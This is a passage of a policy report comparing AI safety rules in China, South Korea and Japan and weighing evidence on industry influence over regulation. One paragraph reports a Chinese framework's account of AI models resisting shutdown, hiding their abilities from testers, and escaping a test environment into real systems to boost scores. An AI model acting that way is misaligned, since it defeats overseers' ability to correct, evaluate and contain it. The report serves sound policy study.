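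TC260 now has a working group for AI safety. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended its meeting in May 2026 and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Industry alliances can also bring security firms and their customers together to write a standard for their own sector, says Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a Chinese state media report. Such a standard may later become an industry or national standard.

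A few senior figures have more direct access to the leadership, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, gives them a formal platform (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

### Testing and filing a Chinese AI service

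Government measures from 2023 apply to generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A company must assess the security of such a service and file its algorithm with the authorities. The national standard is formally a recommendation, but SESEC explains that companies have to follow its requirements in the assessment and submit the report to the regulator. The work has four main steps:

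1. The company samples each source of training data and rejects any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples the data again after collecting it.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It also writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer.
3. It puts at least 1,000 of the 2,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.
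4. It files the results.

The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so a company can't pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether.

Of the 31 risks, eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, and nine concern discrimination. Another 12 cover commercial violations and infringements of individual rights, and the last two cover inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance. The list doesn't mention CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A recipe for a nerve agent would presumably count as endangering national security or as other illegal content. But the test examines a model's written answers to questions, so it doesn't measure whether the model could break into a network if given tools and several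 hours.

The pass marks are also averages across all the risks. A company could write the minimum of 50 questions on one risk and 1,950 on the others, and a model that failed all 50 would lose only about 2.5 percentage points and could still pass. A model could also pass the refusal test after failing every question on one risk, because the minimum is 20 questions out of 500, or 4%, and the standard allows 5% to fail. A regulator would probably notice if a chatbot always helped users incite subversion, but an average is a poor way to control a risk when a single harmful answer may be enough to cause damage.

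After release, the company has to monitor what users enter, suspend service to people who repeatedly enter illegal material, handle complaints, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. It should update its question banks at least monthly, and it must reassess the model after every important update. American state laws also require new reports when a developer substantially changes a model, but they set no pass mark.

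The standard defines a generative AI service as one for the public, so it doesn't cover models that only the developer's staff use. The American rules on public model reports also exclude such models. The standard's definition doesn't clearly cover companies that publish weights without running a service, which matters in a country whose leading developers favour open-weight models.

Chinese regulators can hold up the release of AI products. Companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, finished the rules, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters. Many major products appeared once the rules took effect that August.

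### Frontier risks in China's newer documents

Loss of control appears in Chinese policy papers well before it appears in any compulsory test. In September 2024, TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which did not rule out future AI obtaining resources, copying itself and seeking power. The second version, published a year later, added the principle of preventing loss of control and also dealt with the misuse of AI for CBRN weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the second version to a coalition of regulators, academics and companies, and found Alibaba and Huawei in its acknowledgements.

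TC260 released the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. It worked on the framework with research institutes and companies under CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, puts the number of organisations at 26.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of these dangers as having already happened, describing models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The last description closely matches the July break-in at Hugging Face. The framework also warns that AI is giving more people the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that an agent might start one by itself while pursuing a legitimate task. It lists foreign export controls that cut off chips and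 software as another danger. Chinese officials use the same document to describe a safety problem and to press a grievance against the United States.

The framework is guidance. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the officials who explained it to state media, described a system of company self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. CNR reports that Wang Zhiwei, of CAC's technical support centre, acknowledged that China still lacked routine expert testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of a model's safeguards.

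Observers disagree about how seriously Chinese officials take frontier AI risks. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after China's main AI conference in July, found regulators still focused on political content and called proposals about loss of control unlikely to win support. At that conference Xi Jinping made his first known reference to AI loss of control, but scholars in DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that he meant what foreign safety researchers mean by it. A major state-affiliated think tank ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

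Since then, there have been signs that China is paying more attention to frontier risks. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned on 1 September about frontier models that get around their restrictions and attack real systems. In a policy issued in May, three government bodies had already named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents and told developers to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Outlook India reports would be the first of its kind in the world. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February.

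Until the agent standard is finished, much depends on what companies choose to do. A Chinese industry alliance has organised companies to sign a safety commitment, which Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh class as voluntary. Z.ai, under its earlier name Zhipu AI, also signed the Seoul commitments. In August 2026 the company released GLM-5.3, a model almost as good at hacking as the American ones. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, and it presented the release as a way to help defenders, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company nevertheless delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the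 model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

These decisions put the companies at some disadvantage, since a model that is worse at attack is usually less useful for defence too. The companies may have acted out of real concern, informal pressure from officials, or worry about foreign customers, and the public evidence doesn't show which. The Asia Society's contacts said Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, which suggests most would do more only if a rule required it. Several contacts also argued that American chip restrictions leave developers with less computing power for tests.

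### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. According to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the act has separate rules on transparency, on AI in sensitive fields such as health and hiring, and on frontier models.

South Korea's frontier rules apply from 10^26 operations of training compute, the same figure as in the American state laws, so they probably affect foreign developers more than Korean ones. A developer above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act doesn't require approval before release. Large foreign companies such as OpenAI and Google must appoint a local representative, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI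 and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, which gives the ministry someone to contact.

In South Korea, a national AI committee chaired by the president oversees policy, and a safety institute provides technical expertise. The ministry wrote the decree that fills in the details of the AI Basic Act. It reported a draft to the committee on 8 September 2025 under the slogan "minimum necessary regulation", according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. By then the government had renamed the committee the National AI Strategy Committee. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* interprets the name change as a shift from oversight to economic growth.

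The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* credits "extensive public consultation with stakeholders" and set a comment period from 12 November to 22 December. Two days after the comment period closed, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry would keep the decree largely as drafted. The ministry had rejected calls to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines.

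The timing suggests that formal comments changed little. The ministry announced the delay in fines on 17 September, eight weeks before the comment period opened, so any outside persuasion must have come earlier. Companies clearly benefited from the delay, but reports of the consultation list only the subjects raised, including definitions and safety duties, and not which company asked for what. There is no Korean equivalent of Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 to fill that gap.

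The grace period covers investigations as well as fines. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters, says the ministry will generally defer investigations for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as a death or a human rights violation. The ministry runs its help desk for the act through the Korea Software Industry Association, so companies with questions about their duties get answers from an industry body. This may well produce practical advice, but it also lets the industry influence how businesses first understand the law.

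Translators differ on how the ministry described the delay. IAPP translates it as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", while Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act* uses the milder "regulatory grace period". Chambers adds that the ministry would set its length in consultation with stakeholders. Companies therefore have a say in when penalties for breaking the law begin.

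Those penalties are small in any case. According to Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*, the ministry first orders a company to correct a problem and can fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) if it refuses. California's maximum for a first violation is about 50 times higher. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists refusing an inspection and failing to name a representative as other grounds for liability. For a large developer, the inspection and the publicity would matter far more than the fine.

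### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. It has no compute threshold or filing requirement. Companies that develop or use AI are supposed to cooperate with government measures, but the act does not fine or otherwise penalize those that refuse. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. Other laws, such as those on personal data and copyright, still apply.

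The advice behind the act came mainly from the AI Strategy Council, which the government set up in 2023 under Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. Its members included academics, lawyers and business figures. In February 2025 a study group linked to the council recommended relying on existing laws and companies' voluntary efforts where possible. The act then created an AI Strategic Headquarters of all cabinet ministers, led by the prime minister and advised by an expert panel.

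Japan's industry and communications ministries first issued the AI Guidelines for Business in 2024, and officials updated them in March 2026. The guidelines set out detailed expectations for AI developers and for companies that provide or use AI services. Because they are voluntary, the government can revise them quickly without parliament, and companies can decline to follow them.

Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. It publishes guides on evaluating and red-teaming models, and works with companies and foreign institutes. Like UK AISI, it needs a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model.

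There is less evidence about company influence in Japan than in China or South Korea. Japan's AI act suits companies that prefer voluntary rules, but many Japanese officials also wanted voluntary rules because they thought the country was falling behind in AI. The act also started with so few duties that lobbyists had little to weaken.

### Advice and compulsion compared

| | China | South Korea | Japan |
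|---|---|---|---|
| Main channel for advice | Companies and state institutes draft standards together in TC260 | Presidential committee, ministry consultations and public comment | Expert councils serving the cabinet |
| Main rule | Measures of 2023 and the national standard | AI Basic Act and its decree | AI Promotion Act and voluntary guidelines |
| Trigger | A public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | 10^26 operations, for the frontier duties | None |
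| Before release | Test the service and file the results | Assess and reduce risks | Nothing compulsory under the act |
| After release | Monitor use and retest after important updates | Monitor incidents and report to the ministry | Cooperate with government measures |
| If the developer refuses | Regulators can order it to suspend the service | Corrective order, then a small fine, mostly deferred | Guidance and advice |

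How closely companies are involved in drafting rules doesn't predict how much a state can demand of them. Chinese developers help write the standard, yet their government has more power over AI products than Japan's or South Korea's. A Chinese company on the standards committee TC260 may be able to influence how it has to test a model, but the filing is still mandatory. Japan's government gets its advice from a council led by an academic and can compel almost nothing. In South Korea, companies failed to get the duties suspended but gained at least a year without most of the consequences for breaking them.

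Binding rules also need to cover the right dangers. Suppose a developer trains a closed model with more than 10^26 operations, and the model is excellent at hacking but careful about politics. In China, the model could pass the compulsory content test, because none of the 31 risks it covers concerns hacking skill. In South Korea, the developer would have to assess the danger and tell the ministry, which could order improvements but fine the developer only about $20,000 for ignoring the order. In Japan, the developer could choose whether to follow the guidelines and whether to invite the safety institute to test the model.

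Both gaps could narrow soon. China's mandatory standard for agents would cover some of this behaviour, and South Korea's ministry could impose fines from late January 2027.

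## Whether industry advice changes the rules, and proposed safeguards

Chinese companies sit on the committee that writes their country's AI standard, and South Korean companies benefited when their government deferred fines. Neither fact proves that a company's advice changed a rule. Proving this would require a change that outsiders can trace in the text, a known request for that change, and no better explanation.

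The August 2024 amendments to California's SB 1047 come closest to showing that industry advice changed a rule, because Anthropic's requests are public and the bill's author acknowledged them. The EU drafters' change on discrimination followed a request from two companies, but a legal argument could also explain it. The White House's cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 is harder to attribute to industry advice, because officials and companies negotiated in private.

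This test misses some influence. If a company persuades officials never to propose a duty, the duty won't appear in any draft. Official acknowledgements are a poor substitute for the test, because agencies often cite advice they reject. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 US federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court.

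### Influence, persuasion and capture

Regulatory capture is a more serious charge than influence, though it doesn't require bribery. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory in 1971, wrote that industry as a rule acquires regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026)). *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) summarises his reasoning that a few firms with a lot at stake will work harder to influence a rule than a large public in which each person has little at stake.

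Stigler was mainly concerned with strict rules that keep out new competitors. Later scholars also count rules that are too weak as regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. This definition excludes bad rules that officials wrote without industry influence and good rules that a company suggested.

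Suppose a developer tells officials that it can't fully explain an incident within 24 hours because its engineers need a week to read the logs. If that is true and officials extend the deadline, the company has persuaded them with a good reason and probably improved the rule. If the engineers need only a day and the company wants time to prepare its legal defence, the same extension helps the company and leaves the public worse off. The amendment would look the same in both cases, so outsiders can tell which one occurred only if they know the company's stated reason and can check it.

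People judging whether a rule change was capture also have to agree on what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but other goals included innovation, competitiveness and community empowerment. Two people could therefore accept the same account of how a company changed a rule and still disagree about whether it was capture.

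### What officials can learn from an interested adviser

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than an official but wants a different decision. Because the official knows about the adviser's bias and allows for it, precise advice isn't believable, and the adviser can credibly report only which of a few broad ranges the truth falls into. The official can learn more when their preferences are closer.

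Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The official wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The developer knows the danger and wants a rule 10 points weaker, though not much weaker than that, because a disaster would hurt the company too. If the official believed exact figures from the developer, the developer would report 50 when the danger was 60. The official would learn to add 10, the developer would start subtracting 20, and the official could soon learn nothing from the figures.

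A vaguer report can still work. The developer says "low" if the danger is below 70 and "high" if it is above. The official sets the rule at the middle of the reported range, 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". When the danger is 80, the developer wants a rule of 70. It prefers 85 to 35, so it admits that the danger is high. When the danger is 60, the developer wants a rule of 50. It prefers 35 to 85, so it truthfully says "low".

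Without advice, the official would choose 50 and miss the right level by 25 points on average. The vague report reduces the average miss to 14.5 points, so even a biased adviser is worth hearing. But if the developer wanted a rule 25 or more points weaker, it would always say "low" and the official would learn nothing.

*A model of expertise* (2001) shows that consulting a second expert never helps an official if both experts are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. If experts with opposed biases can also rebut each other in an extended debate, the official may learn the whole truth. So if the White House has already heard from a developer that wants a weaker rule, it would gain little from consulting another such developer, and more from consulting a safety group that wants a stricter rule.

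However, both experts in that model know the truth. A safety group that has never had access to an unreleased AI model can say it distrusts the developer's account, but it can't correct the figures.

### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank staff and others who work on AI policy. Most were in the United States. The researchers didn't approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI at the time.

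| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials at private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund researchers or supply their computing | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold unhelpful facts and publicise helpful ones | 9 |
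| Status | Officials defer to executives' technical reputation or fame | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies pay for content, co-host events and cultivate journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies support candidates or offer officials prestige | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies delay the work of bodies such as standards committees | 1 |
| Information overload | Companies send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

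Companies can set the agenda simply by warning that regulation would let China win an AI race. They also publish their own safety policies, which become the starting point for legislation. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than officials do.

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules designed to keep out competitors. An economist at a think tank said regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run already cost a billion dollars.

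Interviews can reveal dinners and private conversations that leave no public record, but they can't establish whether any of these changed the text of a rule. The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important after seeing it on a list. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before the EU AI Act or any of the American state laws on frontier models took effect.

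### What Birhane and colleagues found in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news reports instead. They listed 27 patterns, ranging from lobbying and bribery to "playing victim", and looked for them in 100 articles. They drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection compiled by experts. The other 75 were Reuters stories published between October 2023 and March 2025, around the times of the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

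They found 249 instances of the patterns. Attempts to shape public debate or knowledge were the most common, followed by evasion of existing law, including disregard for laws (17%) and contentious interpretations of them (14%). The most frequent justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%.

By Wei and colleagues' definition, many of the 249 instances would at most be attempts at capture. A company that breaches copyright law, for example, hasn't changed that law. The total also isn't a count of captured rules, because one article could contain several instances.

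The results also depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but 3% of the Reuters stories. Neither figure shows how common lobbying is, because the experts chose articles about capture and lobbyists do much of their work where reporters can't see it.

Judging what counted as an instance was also difficult. Two researchers read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether any pattern affected regulation, yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. The counts don't support a conclusion that strong. Their list of patterns is more useful as a guide to what investigators should look for.

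### Evidence from drug advisory committees

Drug regulation offers better data because outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often vote on whether it should approve a drug, and researchers can compare those votes with the experts' financial ties. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011.

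Members whose only financial ties were to the company behind the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. If members without ties voted in favour 60% of the time, the first group would do so about 69% of the time and the second about 88%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no significant bias.

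That last result probably doesn't apply to AI. A drug committee usually judges one company's product, so a tie to a rival gives a member a reason to oppose it. An AI council often advises on rules for the whole industry, so if a member owns shares in five developers, each holding may be another reason to prefer light regulation.

Other studies found less bias. Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. A review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), found mixed evidence of bias among committee members.

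The review found a much clearer pattern among members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had between 3.0 and 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The money may not have changed their minds, because a company can pay the travel costs of patients who already like its drug. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected that AI companies similarly support academics who already agree with them.

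### Evidence from public comments

Researchers disagree about how much public comments affect US regulations. Tran and colleagues describe early studies that found little sign of disproportionate business influence, and later studies that found businesses and other well-resourced groups had more effect on final rules. Studies that used software to compare large numbers of comments with the final rules found weak links at best. In a survey of 115 former regulators at the Environmental Protection Agency, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

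Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. This suggests that companies aren't using public comments to overwhelm AI officials with technical evidence. They may, however, be leaving some of the detailed argument to the trade associations that represent them, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did.

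The study measured what commenters supplied, so it doesn't show what officials used. A company that can call the White House has less need to put its evidence in a public comment. Officials never published a draft of the 2026 framework for reviewing frontier models, so there are no public comments on its text to study.

### The case for listening to industry

Excluding people with industry ties has drawbacks. Cooper and Riskind found that after Congress effectively barred FDA committee members with conflicts, the members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval unexpectedly rose. The loss of expertise could be greater in AI, because most people who have trained a frontier model work for a developer or used to.

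Officials who lack practical knowledge can also write rules with unintended effects. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter about foreign users led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. If officials hadn't foreseen this, they would have learned of the risk from a short conversation with an engineer.

Some developers ask for stricter rules. Anthropic, for example, proposed liability for catastrophes. Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave both principled and selfish explanations for such requests, but a selfish motive doesn't make a proposal wrong. For example, a developer may be right that its rivals should test their models, even if it wants them to bear the cost.

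Independent experts have funders and commitments of their own. Wei was a fellow at RAND, the institute that had helped draft President Biden's AI order, and donations to RAND paid for the study. The funders of Birhane's laboratory include the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative, and her paper calls for resistance to corporate power. Readers should know about these ties, as they should know about a company's interest in a rule, but the ties don't refute the research. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that AI threatens established interests in education, health care, law and the media, which could also try to influence a central AI regulator.

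Companies can use accusations of regulatory capture to fight regulation. The forum post *Reverse regulatory capture* describes this tactic, and Wei and colleagues cite a study of how such accusations helped legitimise the deregulation of Boston's ride-for-hire industry.

### Disclosing meetings and edits

Officials can correct for an adviser's bias only if they know about it. In the example above, the official knew that the developer wanted a rule 10 points weaker. Disclosure can reveal such a bias, and it lets outsiders see who asked for what.

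The FDA's experience suggests that disclosing interests is practical. When the agency lets a committee member with a financial conflict take part, it must publish the details at least 15 days before the meeting. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, examined 17 meetings of committees that review opioids. The FDA sent members 496 invitations to these meetings. Conflicts kept members out 15 times, and the agency granted one waiver, to a member who owned stock in two competing firms. But GAO found that the FDA still hadn't issued guidance on how it judges financial conflicts, more than 13 years after Congress required it.

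There is less evidence that disclosure changes decisions. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. Several studies suggest that conflicts among FDA committee members became less common after a 2007 law, but that law capped the number of waivers, which is a stronger measure than publishing them. The review found no similar decline among public speakers, who don't have to disclose their ties. PharmaVoice reported that speakers disclosed a conflict in 43% of 1,481 testimonies over nine years, and the true share with conflicts may be higher.

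Publishing the edits that companies propose has a more certain benefit, because it lets readers trace how companies influenced the rules. Readers can do this for Anthropic's requests on SB 1047, but not for the edits that companies submitted to the White House. Officials could withhold security details and still publish requests about deadlines, exemptions and definitions.

### Balancing the membership

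A balanced committee is meant to stop officials from hearing only one side. The theory supports this when members have opposed interests and can answer each other. The finding on FDA committee members with ties to competing companies is consistent with it. The Federal Advisory Committee Act already requires balance, but this is hard to enforce.

Reserving committee seats for patients, consumers or civil society doesn't guarantee views that differ from industry's. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, but *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* cites an estimate that 68% of patient advocacy groups receive money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. About 12% of the groups reported getting more than half their funding from industry. An AI committee could likewise fill its civil society seats with people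 from groups that developers fund. Members also need access to the same test results as the companies, or they will have no evidence with which to rebut the companies' claims.

In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees where the law allowed. Those members often had no vote, so the agency was giving up a source of information that posed little direct risk to its decisions. For AI, including company staff as non-voting members looks like a better compromise, provided someone else on the committee can challenge them.

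### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period bars people from moving directly between a regulator and the companies it regulates. It addresses the worry that officials will go easy on a future employer. Wei and colleagues suggest stronger limits on jobs after government service, but their interviewees disagreed about how much movement between government and industry already mattered in AI. One expected it to grow once rules took effect, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them.

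Neither the interviews nor the drug studies test whether a cooling-off period works. The drug studies examine ties that advisers already had, and hopes of a future job may affect people differently. The drawback is easier to predict, because few people can test a frontier model, and two years away from the industry would leave much of their knowledge out of date. A narrower rule could bar former officials from lobbying their old colleagues or handling cases they had worked on, while letting them return to research.

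### Paying for independent experts

One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees warned that academics who rely on companies' computing power may end up doing research that serves those companies. Public funding would give them an alternative.

The FDA testimony shows that funding and opinions are often linked, but not that replacing company money with public money would change experts' conclusions. No study here tests this in AI. Public computing has a clearer purpose, because it would let researchers run experiments they can't now afford. Governments also have their own interests. White House officials, for example, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so grants would need to last several years and guarantee the right to publish.

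### Hiring technical staff

Officials who can test a model themselves depend less on advice. In the earlier example, the official who relied on the developer's vague report missed the right level by 14.5 points on average. If the government's own test narrowed the danger to a 20-point range, the official could choose the middle and miss by an average of 5 points without asking the developer.

UK AISI's testers have found flaws in safeguards that developers had missed, which is some direct evidence that Britain's hiring of technical staff has helped. It isn't yet evidence of better rules, because Britain has no frontier AI law.

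Technical staff may also change which rules officials are willing to consider. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that offices with more technical expertise were sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This may be because the staff spot unworkable ideas, or because they share the industry's assumptions, especially where companies help pay for their posts. Public salaries would only partly solve the problem of shared assumptions, because many recruits will still come from the industry.

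Officials also have to use what their testers find, and CAISI's results apparently had little effect on the June export controls.
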